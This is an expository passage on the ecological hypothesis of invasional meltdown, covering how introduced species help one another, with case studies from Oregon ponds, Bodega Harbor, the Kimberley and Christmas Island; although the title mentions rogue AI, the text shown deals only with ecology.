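# Invasional meltdown: how invasive species help one another, and whether rogue AI systems could

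## How introduced species affect one another

People have long carried other species with them, some on purpose, as crops, livestock or game, and others by accident, in soil, cargo or ships' ballast water. A species brought to a place this way is non-native there. Only a fraction of non-native species cause trouble. An invader is a non-native species that is established, meaning its population sustains itself without further arrivals, and is spreading.

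Many lakes and islands hold several invasive species, and ecologists long assumed that these species mostly hinder one another. A rival hypothesis, invasional meltdown, holds that they help one another so much that invasions accelerate. Distinguishing the two requires specifying what kind of help one species gives another, and when. Ecologists call such help facilitation, which covers any effect of one species that increases another's establishment, growth, spread or impact.

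### The stages of an invasion

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread in its glossary entry *invasion stages*. A species must overcome barriers to move from one stage to the next. A garden plant, for example, has to cross an ocean, escape from cultivation, survive, reproduce and then disperse into new surroundings, and it can fail at any step. The scheme follows *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues.

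In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) define impact as any measurable change that an introduction causes in nature, the economy or society. They note that some form of impact occurs at every stage of an invasion. Popular accounts often add it as a last stage instead.

The effect of help depends on where in this sequence it comes. A host animal that brings its own microbes carries them over the first barrier, which is geographical. Help with establishment decides whether a newcomer joins the resident species, so it changes the number of invaders. Later help doesn't change that number but can still matter a great deal. Ricciardi and Simberloff (2025), in *Revisiting invasional meltdown*, describe such a case on the Californian coast. The non-native eastern gem clam had lived there at low density for decades. Then the European green crab arrived and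 ate the native clams down to about a tenth of their former numbers. With fewer competitors, the gem clam became abundant.

Ecologists call help obligate if the recipient would fail without it, and facultative if the recipient would only do less well. The crab's help to the gem clam was facultative, at least for establishment, because the clam was there first. Ricciardi and Simberloff consider facultative help more common than obligate help in some ecosystems.

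### Who gains and who loses

The usual shorthand for an interaction between two species is a pair of signs, one for the effect on each.

Mutualism (+/+) benefits both species. Introduced channel catfish in the San Juan River, in the American Southwest, eat the fruit of Russian olive, an introduced riverside tree. *Invasion Meltdown*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that catfish that ate only the fruit kept their weight but hardly grew, and that seeds that had passed through a catfish germinated better than seeds carried by water. According to the dissertation's energy models, the fruit supports 46% of the river's catfish biomass.

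In commensalism (+/0), one species benefits and the other is unaffected. Zebra mussels, a small Eurasian species that now covers lake beds in North America, leave clumps of shell that give the European faucet snail shelter and surfaces to graze. The snail becomes more numerous, with no obvious benefit to the mussel.

Exploitation (+/−) covers predators, parasites and grazers. The round goby, an introduced fish, eats zebra mussels. This is classed as facilitation because the goby benefits from the mussel's presence, while the mussel reproduces so fast that the losses barely reduce its population. Ricciardi and Simberloff therefore treat the pair as, in effect, a commensalism. Including predators that eat introduced prey raises any tally of "positive" interactions among invaders.

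Competition (−/−) harms both species. Bullfrog and green frog tadpoles, for example, compete in the ponds of eastern North America, where both frogs are native. The signs can depend on conditions as well as on the species involved. In work by Oduor and colleagues, cited by Ricciardi and Simberloff, the nutrient level determined whether non-native plants growing together competed or helped each other.

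### Indirect effects: the bullfrog and the bluegill

In all four examples, one species affects the other directly. An indirect effect passes through a third species or through the habitat, and it is easy to miss because the two species it links may never come into contact.

The American bullfrog and the bluegill, a sunfish popular with anglers, are both native to the eastern United States. People introduced them to the Pacific Northwest, where many ponds had held no fish. Bullfrogs thrived in ponds with bluegill. *Indirect facilitation of an anuran invasion by non-native fishes* (Adams, Pearl and Bury, 2003) tested an explanation in Oregon's Willamette Valley, which is that bluegill eat the native dragonfly nymphs that prey on bullfrog tadpoles.

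The researchers set up enclosures in a pond, each with a dozen dragonfly larvae and 50 tadpoles, according to The Oregonian's *Bullfrogs reap the benefits of bluegill dietary preference* (2003). Without fish, the larvae killed every tadpole in all four trials. With sunfish present, a large share of the tadpoles survived. The team also surveyed 85 wetlands and found that the best predictors of bullfrog numbers were the presence of non-native fish and pond depth.

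The survey alone would prove little, because deep, permanent ponds suit both species and the two could occur together without either affecting the other. The enclosures rule out that explanation, because tadpoles with and without fish were in the same pond. But survival in a pen with a chosen number of predators is not a measure of the size of a wild population. Each part of the study makes up fairly well for the other's weakness.

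Bluegill don't eat bullfrog tadpoles because the tadpoles taste bad to them. The US Geological Survey (USGS), where the researchers worked, said in a statement on the study that bluegill do eat native frogs and can wipe out whole populations of them. Native fish do not help the bullfrog as bluegill do, because they have small mouths, eat fewer of the large dragonfly larvae and mostly live in streams.

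*Direct and Indirect Effects of Predators on Two Anuran Species* reported the same pattern in an earlier experiment in a divided pond, where bullfrogs survived only alongside bluegill. Laboratory trials helped explain why. Bullfrog tadpoles move more than green frog tadpoles, which exposes them to dragonfly larvae and salamanders, while green frog tadpoles are less noxious and so more vulnerable to bluegill. Bluegill therefore help bullfrogs by reducing the number of their predators and by eating their competitors.

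Nothing in this work suggests that the bullfrog helps the bluegill in return, so the pair counts as an indirect commensalism. But following a chain of effects further can show that both species benefit. Ricciardi and Simberloff hypothesize such a loop for the zebra mussel and the faucet snail, which the mussel shelters. The snail carries parasitic flatworms that kill diving ducks, and diving ducks eat zebra mussels. If the loop is strong enough, the mussel benefits in return, but nobody has yet measured the whole loop.

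### Biotic resistance, enemy release and colonization pressure

Classical theory expects a resident community to resist newcomers, as the Oregon dragonflies did. This biotic resistance comes from the competitors, predators and diseases already present. The British ecologist Charles Elton gave the best-known version of the idea in his 1958 book *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, arguing that communities rich in species are harder to invade. *Invasion triangle* (Perkins, Leger and Nowak, 2011) gives two reasons why that might be so. A community with more species uses up the available resources more completely, and it is more likely to include a species able to resist the newcomer.

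In 1990 the ecologist Ted Case put the argument into mathematical form, with model communities of competing species in which establishment became rarer as the number of residents rose. Simple arithmetic of the same general type shows why. Let a species living alone have an abundance of 1. A rare newcomer then grows at the rate

1 − (α₁N₁ + α₂N₂ + … + αₙNₙ),

where N is the abundance of each resident and α is how strongly that resident holds the newcomer back. If the result is positive the newcomer gets in, and if it is negative the newcomer dies out. Suppose that residents hold one another back with a strength of 0.5 and the newcomer with a strength of 0.6. With n residents, each settles at an abundance of 2/(n + 1), and the newcomer's growth rate is 1 − 1.2n/(n + 1). Against one resident that is 0.4, against three it is 0.1, against five it is zero, and against nine it is −0.08. Each resident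 gets scarcer as the community fills, but their combined weight goes up.

Case's communities contained only competitors. Including help between species can reverse the outcome. If one resident in the community of nine helps the newcomer, with α at −0.2 instead of 0.6, and everything else stays the same, the newcomer's growth rate rises from −0.08 to +0.08 and it establishes itself. Which calculation better describes real communities is an empirical question.

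The evidence is mixed on Elton's idea that more diverse communities are better at resisting invasion. Theory and experiments tend to support it, but field surveys of plants often find more invaders where there are more native species. In *Plant diversity increases resistance to invasion*, Naeem, Knops and colleagues attribute this conflict to outside factors that surveys do not control for. Levine and D'Antonio similarly concluded in their 1999 review, *Elton revisited*, that the conditions that favor many native species, such as plentiful resources, probably favor invaders too.

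Bacteria allow a cleaner test. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) assembled 17 communities, each from a pool of 20 species, let them settle for six days, added an invader and waited six more. Invaders succeeded in 3% of attempts on communities where few species had survived and in 13% of attempts on the richer ones, the reverse of Elton's prediction. This was because communities whose abundances kept fluctuating both kept more species and were easier to invade. Invaders succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts on fluctuating communities and 1 of 60 on stable ones. Yet when the team made competition stronger or enlarged the starting pool, invasion became harder, as the classical models imply. The number of species is therefore a poor guide to resistance unless other conditions are the same. Facilitation may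 complicate the relationship further. In the simulations of *Revisiting the invasion paradox* (2024), where microbes could promote as well as inhibit one another's growth through the chemicals around them, resistance was often strongest at an intermediate number of species.

Enemy release happens when a species leaves its enemies behind. A plant that arrives without the insects and diseases that kept it in check at home may grow far better in its new range, if nothing there takes their place. This advantage can fade, since continued introductions may eventually bring the old enemies along. The bullfrog's case is different, because the bluegill removed an enemy that the bullfrog met on arrival.

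Colonization pressure is the number of species introduced to a place over a period, whether or not they establish. It can produce a rising count of invaders even when none of them help one another. If one introduced species in ten establishes, then 50 introductions in one decade yield five new residents and 100 in the next yield ten. The number of new residents per decade doubles only because more species were introduced. Ricciardi and Simberloff want colonization pressure to serve as the null model, the explanation to rule out first.

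Damage can increase in the same way. *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?* (Ricciardi, 2026) presents data from 17 large lakes, rivers and marine areas, which had about one severely damaging invader for every ten established non-native species. Ricciardi calls this "ecological roulette" because each newly established species could be a severely damaging one. The data count species that established rather than species that people introduced, so they measure colonization pressure only indirectly.

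### Adding up impacts

Suppose a pond holds 100 native snails. One invader alone would kill 20 of them, and a second alone would kill 30. If the two together kill 50, their impacts are additive. If they kill 70, the impacts are synergistic, meaning greater than the sum of the separate effects. If they kill 35, the impacts are antagonistic, meaning less than that sum.

By the definition above, two invaders can have an antagonistic effect even if neither interferes with the other. If the first kills 20% of the snails it meets and the second kills 30%, together they kill 44 out of 100 rather than 50, because the second has fewer snails left to kill. Ricciardi points out that the same group of invaders can have additive, synergistic and antagonistic effects on different properties of one ecosystem.

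Facilitation does not guarantee synergy either. A long-term amphibian study by Rowe and colleagues at USGS, published in 2019, looked again at the bullfrog and its fish. Neither invader appeared to be driving the decline of native amphibians in general. The two together did have a cumulative negative effect on the persistence of the red-legged frog, but a cumulative effect is not necessarily larger than the sum of their separate effects.

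### Help to an individual and help to a population

An introduced bee that pollinates an introduced weed helps that plant set seed, but it helps the weed's population only if pollen was in short supply and the extra seeds become extra plants. Whether helping individuals also helps the population is one of the main disputes over the evidence for meltdown, according to Ricciardi and Simberloff. The same doubt applies to ants that guard introduced insects from predators, since guarding them changes little if predators were not limiting the insects' numbers.

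An introduced bee could pollinate some plants without much changing their numbers. *Dicentra canadensis*, a native woodland herb of North America, spreads more by clonal growth than by seed. *Demographic consequences of greater clonal than sexual reproduction in Dicentra canadensis* reports an experiment that gave some plants extra pollen and kept pollinators off others. Neither treatment significantly changed the population's growth rate, which mostly stayed close to the level at which numbers hold steady.

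By contrast, a better pollinator would clearly increase seed production in western Washington's Scotch broom, a European shrub that has invaded several continents. *Ecological factors affecting rates of spread in Cytisus scoparius*, Parker's 1996 thesis, found that insects there visited only 3% to 30% of the flowers, depending on the site and year. Adding pollen by hand raised fruit set by 280% to 2,620% on average.

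More seed does not always produce more broom. *A Modelling Approach to Estimate the Effect of Exotic Pollinators* (2006) examined a proposal to introduce a European bumblebee to Australia, where broom is already a weed. In a model with no crowding, better pollination made the broom population grow faster. In a second model, where seedlings could come up only in a limited number of suitable spots, as they do in Australian stands, it made almost no difference to how much ground the broom finally held. The bee would therefore help broom while it was still spreading into open ground, but hardly at all once the suitable spots were full. The researchers could not calculate how much faster broom would spread in Australia because they lacked data on how ants there move the seeds, though studies of broom in California suggest that more seed leads to faster spread.

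## What invasional meltdown means and what it would take to show it

When an invasive bee increases an invasive weed's population, one invader is helping another. Whether this counts as invasional meltdown depends on which of several definitions ecologists use. The original definition combines a modest claim about species helping one another with a bold claim about invasions accelerating.

### The 1999 definition and its evidence

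The ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle introduced the term "invasional meltdown" in *Positive Interactions of Nonindigenous Species* (1999). It refers to a process in which non-native species help one another invade, which makes them more likely to survive or to affect the ecosystem and may make their effects larger. They wrote that the result is "an accelerating accumulation of introduced species and effects", whereas the biotic resistance hypothesis predicts a slowdown.

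Invaders can help one another without invasions accelerating, and later writers have often left acceleration out of the definition. Jeschke and colleagues (2012), reviewing six major hypotheses about invasions, took meltdown to mean that invaders already present make it easier for more species to invade. In *Two's company*, the abstract of a conference talk, even Simberloff (2015) quoted only the part of the definition about help.

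Simberloff and Von Holle based the hypothesis on a search of published studies. Von Holle told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Simberloff and Von Holle 1999*, that she did most of the searching as a graduate student. She and Simberloff compiled cases in which invaders occurred together, such as pigs that disturb the ground and spread non-native species across it. They concluded that introduced species often interact and that help is at least as common as harm. Pollination, seed dispersal and changes to the habitat seemed to be common and often important forms of help. They also found little evidence that interference among introduced species does much to stop further invasions.

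Such a tally counts only the interactions that biologists noticed and wrote up, so it may miss an introduced species that died out because a resident invader ate it. It also gives a slight benefit the same weight as a lethal predator. Simberloff and Von Holle noted that researchers had rarely determined how the interactions affected populations. The search therefore showed that help among invaders is widespread, but not that it outweighs harm.

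Ricciardi and Simberloff recount that earlier writers had seen parts of the pattern. Elton, who later argued for biotic resistance, described in 1927 how European starlings spread the seeds of English blackberry in New Zealand. Howarth, writing in 1985 about introduced invertebrates in Hawaii, reasoned that non-native species can create new niches, which native species or further newcomers may then fill. The historian Alfred Crosby came closest to a community-wide version in *Ecological Imperialism* (1986). He called the livestock, weeds, insects and diseases that traveled with European colonists a "portmanteau biota" and argued that they succeeded as a team because they had evolved together.

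Von Holle believed that the word "meltdown" came out of a brainstorming session at a workshop led by the ecologist Ingrid Parker. The word is borrowed from "mutational meltdown" in genetics, in which harmful mutations shrink a small population, and the smaller it gets, the faster further harmful mutations build up. Simberloff later complained that some people had redefined the term by analogy with nuclear meltdowns, and that others used it for any place with many invaders.

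### Four claims with one name

The weakest claim is that one invader helps another. Von Holle found an example on Cape Cod, where few non-native plants grow in the dry, poor soil. Many non-native plants flourish under black locust, a non-native tree that adds nitrogen to the soil. She found no sign that they help the tree in return.

It is harder to show that two invaders help each other, as the catfish and Russian olive of the San Juan River seem to. Ricciardi and Simberloff say that experiments have still proved relatively few such cases.

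The term can also refer to help among three or more species. Heimpel and colleagues described eleven Eurasian species in North America that may form a network of this kind. European buckthorn, a shrub, and a European earthworm help each other. The buckthorn also feeds two crop pests, a rust fungus and the soybean aphid, and the aphid in turn feeds non-native beetles and a parasitic wasp. Part of this network is conjecture, because researchers have assumed, but not measured, that the aphid increased the numbers of its predators across the region.

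The strongest claim is that invaders and their impacts accumulate at an increasing rate. Of the four claims, only this one contradicts biotic resistance. The other three are compatible with it, because a community can resist most newcomers and still contain a few invaders that help one another. Ricciardi and Simberloff acknowledge that researchers have rarely demonstrated this acceleration.

In 2018, Braga and colleagues asked ecologists to distinguish between one-way help, two-way help and help among several species. None of the three guarantees that invasions will accelerate. Two invaders can make each other abundant without any more species getting in. Invasions could also accelerate without two-way help, if each invader opened the way for the next. *Zebra mussel beds*, a study of invasive gobies that find more prey among zebra mussels, described this help as contributing to meltdown.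 But it added that meltdown happens to a whole community, so an interaction between a few species cannot be decisive evidence for it.

### What the strong claim requires

The strong claim rests on five premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Invaders interact often. A survey would have to trace indirect effects as well as meetings. If most invaders in a lake turned out to have no effect on one another, the claim would fail there.
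2. Help is at least as common as harm. Testing this takes a count of all the interactions in one place, including the harmful and the neutral, with a measure of the strength of each. The count should also cover introductions that failed.
3. Help changes populations. Researchers can remove the helper, or add it, and follow the other species' numbers for long enough to see whether they change. Better growth or more seed isn't enough.
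4. Help lets further species in. The best test would introduce the same species to similar sites with and without the helper. Where that is unethical or impractical, a historical record can substitute, provided that it includes failed introductions.
5. The process feeds itself. The newcomers must in turn make invasion easier for later arrivals. Ricciardi and Simberloff propose experiments on whole ecosystems, using replicated tanks, plots of land, islands or lakes. Von Holle thought that the order in which invaders arrive also called for an experiment, and in 2016 she knew of nobody who had done one.

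An example shows why the last premise matters. Suppose people introduce 100 species to an island every decade and 5% of them establish. If a helper then arrives and raises the chance of establishment to 8%, the island gains eight species a decade instead of five, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Now suppose instead that every species that establishes raises the chance for later arrivals by a tenth of a percentage point. If S is the number of species established so far, the next decade's gain is

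100 × (0.05 + 0.001 × S).

Starting from zero, the island gains 5 species in the first decade, 5.5 in the second, 6.05 in the third and almost 12 in the tenth. Each decade's gain is 1.1 times the one before. This is the self-feeding process described by the strong claim, though it must eventually end as the supply of new species runs out.

Colonization pressure alone would produce the same record if each introduced species' chance of establishing stayed at 5% and the number of introductions rose by 10% a decade. The share of introduced species that establish can distinguish the two explanations, because it rises in a meltdown but stays flat under colonization pressure alone. A warmer climate or more disturbed land could also raise that share, so a rise would need a further check.

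### The dispute of 2006

Simberloff reviewed the idea in 2006 under the subtitle "Important phenomenon, unfortunate metaphor, or both?" The ecologist Jessica Gurevitch replied with a commentary, *Meltdowns, snowballs and positive feedbacks*. According to Ricciardi and Simberloff, the controversy was about whether the reported cases of help had changed any species' population, and how often such help matters compared with biotic resistance, enemy release and the other factors acting on an invader at the same time.

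Von Holle remembered a different main point, that field researchers kept finding one invader helping another but didn't document the effect in the other direction. She called that return effect "the invasional meltdown part". This standard is stricter than the 1999 paper's, which accepted cases where one species gains and the other is unaffected. She also thought the exchange was premature, because such complicated interactions take much longer than five or six years to uncover.

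That was a reasonable defense in 2006, but it has since weakened. In 2015 Simberloff still wrote that studies often failed to confirm an effect on populations, and in 2025 he and Ricciardi listed both questions as important to test further. His better answer is that the same gap exists for competition and predation. Ecologists who accept a reported case of competition between invaders without population data shouldn't demand such data only when the species help each other. But applying the same standard to both leaves many claims of biotic resistance unproven too.

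It is harder to show how much a helper matters compared with resident enemies. An experiment would have to vary the two separately. If removing the enemies increased an invader's abundance tenfold and adding the helper increased it by a tenth, the help would be real but would explain little about which species invade.

### Secondary invasion

Secondary invasion is a narrower idea that does not depend on whether invasions accelerate. It means an invasion that succeeds because an earlier invader changed the receiving community. In *Secondary invasion*, O'Loughlin and Green (2017) found 73 ecological publications that used the term, but only 14 used it in this sense. The most common meaning was the further spread of one invader.

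A proposed strict version of invasional meltdown requires that one species could not have invaded at all without another. This can happen in two ways. In "true entry", the community keeps a species out until an earlier invader removes the obstacle, as happened with a giant snail on Christmas Island after invasive ants killed the native crabs. In "population release", the species is already present but stays scarce until the other invader arrives.

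Population release is easy to confuse with a delay that has some other cause, since many introduced species stay scarce for decades before they spread. *Mimosa pigra*, a shrub introduced to tropical Australia, was harmless for about a century, then spread rapidly around the time introduced water buffalo became established in the area. Lonsdale attributed its spread to floodwater carrying the seeds, but the rate of spread also closely tracked the number of buffalo. To tell the explanations apart, O'Loughlin and Green want data on when each species arrived, how its population changed, how it interacted with others and how the community changed over time.

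Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Secondary invasion re‐redefined*, objected that the strict definition leaves almost nothing to study, and counted only two of O'Loughlin and Green's cases that might meet it. They argued that most communities are open to invasion and that most invaders that had help would have got in anyway. They proposed calling the strict cases "invader-contingent" and the general class "invader-facilitated". O'Loughlin and Green (2018), in *Secondary invasion un‐undefined*, defended the need for consistent terms. The distinction is useful whatever the names, because only contingent entry adds a species that would otherwise be absent.

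### Green crabs and gem clams

One of the two strict cases is the gem clam of California, which became abundant after green crabs ate its native competitors. The clam came from the East Coast in the late 1800s, escaped from oyster shipments into San Francisco Bay, and reached Bodega Harbor by about 1960, according to UC Davis's *Harbor invaders could trigger meltdown coastal ecosystems*. After the crab arrived in 1993, clam numbers there increased about a hundredfold, according to the *Species Regional Summary* of NEMESIS, a database of marine invaders.

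The timing alone could be a coincidence, as with the shrub and the buffalo, but the biologist Edwin Grosholz tested both steps of the explanation. Green crabs preferred native clams to gem clams when offered both. Native clams strongly suppressed the gem clam at their old densities, but had no significant effect on its growth at the low densities left by the crab. Together with counts from before and after the crab's arrival, these experiments make a strong case that one invader changed another's population.

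But they don't show a meltdown in the strong sense. The crab didn't help any new species establish itself in the harbor. O'Loughlin and Green say the gem clam had been unable to establish itself before the crab came, but by then it had already lived there for about thirty years. The evidence also doesn't show that the clam helped the crab, or that the clam's abundance made it easier for other species to invade.

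The case does suggest how impacts could accelerate without further arrivals. Ricciardi and Simberloff use the term "sleeper populations" for non-native species that stay scarce for a long time and then become abundant. If a harbor contains many of them, a single new invader could allow several to become abundant at once, and damage would grow faster than the number of species. Testing this would require tracking all the scarce non-native species in a harbor, including those that stayed scarce, and comparing them with the same species in harbors without the crab.

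### Cane toads and feral cats

In Australia, non-native cane toads poison the native monitor lizards that eat them. In *Invasional meltdown-under*, Doody, Rhind and colleagues (2023) used cameras and animal tracks to follow the consequences at three sites in northwestern Australia's Kimberley region. They collected more than 4,000 trap days of data in seven years within an eleven-year period. After the toads came, two species of monitor lizard declined by 97% to 99%. Five years after the loss of the yellow-spotted monitor, a top predator, feral cats were detected on average more than ten times as often as before.

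The team's explanation is that cats and this lizard eat similar prey, so the toads removed a competitor. They class the case as a type of invasional meltdown in which the cat benefits and there is no detected effect on the toad. The label fits the 1999 paper's use of the term, which includes one-way help.

The evidence for the link is weaker than in Bodega Harbor. The study compared the same sites before and after the toads arrived, so something else that changed over those years could have caused the increase in cats, and the team says an unknown factor may have. Detections can also rise because cats move more or use different paths. The numbers are also small, with an estimated rise of 3.3 to 8.7 cats per site. Counts from sites that toads had not yet reached would show whether cats were increasing anyway, and an experiment on how the lizards affect cats would test the proposed competition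 directly.

Even if the explanation is right, the toads helped cats by disrupting a food web in ways that benefited many animals, not invaders in particular. *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community* (Doody, Rhind and colleagues, 2017) had already reported that the loss of monitor lizards also led to increases in their prey, including smaller lizards, snakes, turtles, crocodiles and birds. Counts of cats and lizards cannot show whether the change makes it easier for further non-native species to invade.

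### The wider concept of 2025

Ricciardi and Simberloff now propose five mechanisms of meltdown, which can act separately or together.

Generalized facilitation is the 1999 idea that invaders of any origin may help one another. In the northwestern Atlantic in the 1990s, a European bryozoan, a tiny animal that grows in colonies, encrusted native kelp and made it brittle, so storms stripped it away. More light reached the seabed, and *Codium fragile*, a Japanese alga, grew there. A disease of sea urchins spared the alga from grazing, and the alga replaced the kelp. Ricciardi and Simberloff consider support for this mechanism limited, because the literature contains many examples of pairs of helpful invaders but few of whole communities being transformed.

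In keystone facilitation, one invader provides a disproportionate share of the help. It is often an ecosystem engineer, a species that changes the physical environment and so changes the resources available to others. Zebra mussels are the standard example, and both experiments and field surveys support the mechanism.

Another possibility is that successive introductions reunite species that evolved together. A parasitic flatworm of the Black Sea and Caspian region needs three hosts in turn: the zebra mussel, a fish of the carp family, and the pikeperch. Once the mussel and the pikeperch had invaded inland lakes in Europe, the parasite could complete its life cycle there, and it killed large numbers of native fish. Ricciardi and Simberloff see support for this mechanism in such cases, but add that researchers have rarely tested it formally. Rising trade with one region would also bring in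 species that share an evolutionary history, whether or not they help one another.

In a punctuated meltdown, bursts of invasion alternate with quiet periods. In Hawaii, an African grass promoted fires. After the fires, the soil released nitrogen faster, and the nitrogen favored the grass. When the release slowed again, the grass declined, and a non-native tree took over instead of the original vegetation. The evidence for this mechanism is limited too.

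Finally, one invader can help another through a native species. In southeastern Australia, the invasive alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* causes a native clam to push nearly a third of its shell out of the sediment. *Codium fragile* settles on the exposed shells and does not occur there without *Caulerpa*.

Each addition makes ecological sense, but together they make the concept harder to refute. Under the wider version, a case can still count as meltdown if a single species provides most of the help, or if native species also benefit, unless those natives hold back further invaders. Punctuated meltdown is the hardest addition to test, because a rising count of invaders can support the hypothesis and a flat count can be interpreted as a pause. Ricciardi and Simberloff admit that such pauses could be missed in data with coarse time scales.

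Finding no meltdown in particular lakes, however many, does not refute the general claim that it sometimes happens. The claim that communities sometimes resist invasion is just as hard to refute, so it is more useful to ask how often each happens. A claim that meltdown happened in a particular place is easier to refute. It is wrong if the rise in invasions disappears once researchers allow for colonization pressure, or if newcomers do equally well where the supposed helpers are missing.

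Each mechanism can also be tested. If shared evolutionary history matters, species from the same region should establish more often per introduction than species without that shared history. If a keystone facilitator is responsible, newcomers should do worse where it is absent. But a single facilitator may raise the invasion rate only once, as in the island example, so showing a meltdown in the strong sense requires evidence that the rate kept rising afterwards. A pause counts as evidence for punctuated meltdown only if researchers identify what is holding invaders back, and predict what would end the pause, before the next burst begins.

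## Mutualism between invaders: crazy ants and scale insects on Christmas Island

Ricciardi and Simberloff call Christmas Island an excellent example of a meltdown involving several species. The island is an Australian territory of 135 square kilometers in the Indian Ocean, about 350 kilometers south of Indonesia, and rainforest covers roughly three-quarters of it. The yellow crazy ant and a sap-sucking scale insect keep each other at enormous densities there and have changed the forest from floor to canopy. Researchers have manipulated the ants, the native crabs and the leaf litter in separate experiments, so there is separate evidence for most steps in this process.

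### From scarce ant to supercolony

Red land crabs dominate the floor of intact forest, at densities of up to almost two per square meter. They eat fallen leaves, seedlings and some invaders, which keeps the ground open and gives the forest much of its biotic resistance.

The ant reached the island by accident in the first half of the twentieth century. *Invasional 'meltdown' on an oceanic island* (O'Dowd, Green and Lake, 2003) reports that it then persisted for decades at extremely low density, with no obvious effect on native species. In 1989 researchers first detected a supercolony, a very dense population with many queens. Supercolonies spread from the mid-1990s, and by 2001 they covered about 25 square kilometers, a quarter of the rainforest. Parks Australia, the agency that runs the island's national park, says a supercolony can hold 1,000 ants per square meter.

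Ants in such numbers need a lot of food, and much of it comes from scale insects, which feed on tree sap and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. Ants climb the trunks, drink the honeydew and carry it back down. In return, some ants chase away the scale insects' predators. The ants' most important partner is the yellow lac scale, which feeds on at least 21 of the island's tree species.

The ants kill crabs by swarming over them and spraying formic acid on their eyes and mouthparts. A crab usually dies within 48 hours, and the ants eat it and nest in its burrow. Crabs that live far from any supercolony are also at risk, because they walk to the sea every year to breed and some of their routes pass through one. A patch of forest can lose its crabs this way without ever having had a supercolony, and ecologists on the island call such forest "ghosted". O'Dowd and colleagues cite an estimate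 that the ants killed 10 to 15 million crabs over several years, a quarter to a third of the population.

### Six pairs of sites

In 1998 and 1999, O'Dowd and colleagues measured the damage at six one-hectare sites inside supercolonies, each paired with an uninvaded site of similar structure less than 200 meters away. They counted crab burrows, dead crabs and seedlings in 60 plots on the ground. To count scale insects in the canopy, they pulled down branches with a slingshot and line.

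| Average per site | Invaded forest | Uninvaded forest |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows per 80 m² | 2.3 | 95.7 |
| Dead crabs per 80 m² | 51.8 | 0 |
| Ground under leaf litter | 87% | 43% |
| Seedlings per 80 m² | 1,376 | 45 |
| Seedling species per 80 m² | 22.2 | 6.3 |
| Scale insects per 20 cm of stem | 115 | 8 |
| Canopy shoots with new growth | 73% | 96% |

With the crabs gone, leaves piled up and many seedlings survived. The seedlings also included more species, so a simple count of plant species would make the invasion look beneficial. But just over half of the canopy trees in invaded forest showed dieback, compared with 18% in uninvaded forest. Scale insects drain sap from the trees, and their surplus honeydew coats the leaves and feeds sooty molds, which reduce photosynthesis.

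One of the dominant trees, the Tahitian chestnut, suffered most. It made up 24% of the seedlings on uninvaded plots and 0.1% on invaded ones. Of the 24 dead canopy trees counted at two invaded sites, 21 were Tahitian chestnuts, although the species made up only about a quarter of the living trees. The invasion may therefore change both the number of seedlings and the mix of tree species in the future forest.

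Differences that existed before the invasion are unlikely to explain the contrast between invaded and uninvaded sites. The researchers had visited these areas since 1989, the ants had arrived only one or two years before the study, and the two groups of sites had similar canopy trees. Earlier experimental work also supports the findings for the forest floor, since removing crabs from plots of 25 square meters produced the same changes in litter and seedlings. The evidence for the canopy was weaker. Ants and scale insects were abundant in the same places, but the ants might have caused the scale insects to multiply, or they might have formed supercolonies where scale insects were already abundant.

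Later work found that the invasion also affected birds. *Effects of an alien ant invasion* reported that counts of the island's emerald dove, which feeds only on the ground, were 9 to 14 times lower in invaded forest. The island thrush raised fewer young there. But the Christmas Island white-eye, a small bird of the understory and canopy, was more numerous, apparently because it eats the scale insects. *Invasive ants disrupt frugivory by endemic island birds* reported that birds handled model fruits less than half as often in invaded forest as elsewhere. Keeping ants off displays of fruit increased handling three- to sixfold, so the ants themselves were driving birds away, in addition to any effect they had by changing the habitat.

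### Which insect helps which

Abbott and Green (2007), in *Collapse of an ant scale mutualism in a rainforest on Christmas Island*, tested whether the scale insects depend on the ants. They used toxic bait to remove ants from forest patches of 9 to 35 hectares each. Large patches were needed because ants from outside would quickly reoccupy small ones. Within 11 weeks, ant activity on the ground and on trunks had fallen by 98% to 100% in the treated patches and had stayed the same in the untreated ones.

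Twelve months later, the density of scale insects in the canopies of three tree species had dropped by 100%. On one, *Barringtonia racemosa*, scale insects also declined in the patches that still had ants, so the experiment shows no effect of ants for that tree. On the other two, the Tahitian chestnut and *Syzygium nervosum*, the experiment establishes that ants sustain the high densities of scale insects. It shows this effect at the population level, which most reported cases of help among invaders do not.

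Several kinds of study provide evidence that the scale insects also help the ants. *Carbohydrate supply drives colony size, aggression, and impacts of an invasive ant* (Wittman, O'Dowd and Green, 2018) compared the ants' diet in sparse and dense populations using stable isotopes, variants of chemical elements that leave a trace of what an animal has eaten. Ants from dense populations got more of their food from plant sources, including honeydew. In the laboratory, colonies with more sugar grew larger, reproduced faster and lost fewer workers. Their ants were also more active and more aggressive toward opponents. Sugar may therefore make a colony more dangerous to crabs by making its ants more numerous, more active and more aggressive.

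A laboratory colony has few of the limits that a wild one faces, and dense wild populations might eat more honeydew because they have used up other food. *A tiny wasp could save Christmas Island's spectacular red crabs* (The Conversation, 2016) describes a field experiment that partly addresses these problems. When researchers cut ants off from scale insects, ant activity on the ground fell by 95% in four weeks. This is good evidence that the ants rely on honeydew, but weaker evidence that the colony would die without it, because activity can fall faster than the number of ants.

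Together, these studies make the mutualism between the ant and the lac scale one of the best supported between invaders. Each species increases the other's abundance, which leads to further gains for both. Ricciardi and Simberloff point out that the ant had lived on the island for decades, so it did not need the scale insects to establish itself, though it apparently needed them to become superabundant.

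It is less certain why the explosion came so late. Ricciardi and Simberloff describe the scale insects as recently introduced, which would explain the timing. However, O'Dowd and colleagues classed the lac scale as cryptogenic, meaning that they could not tell whether it was native or introduced. This mattered to the argument because if the lac scale were native, the main mutualism would be between an invader and a native species. Later researchers found that the lac scale is native to Southeast Asia, but that does not establish when it reached Christmas Island.

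O'Dowd and colleagues also claimed that the joint impacts were synergistic. They never measured the separate impacts, but the claim is plausible. The ant alone did no obvious harm for decades, and the scale insects became scarce when ants were removed, so neither seems able to do much damage by itself.

### The giant African land snail

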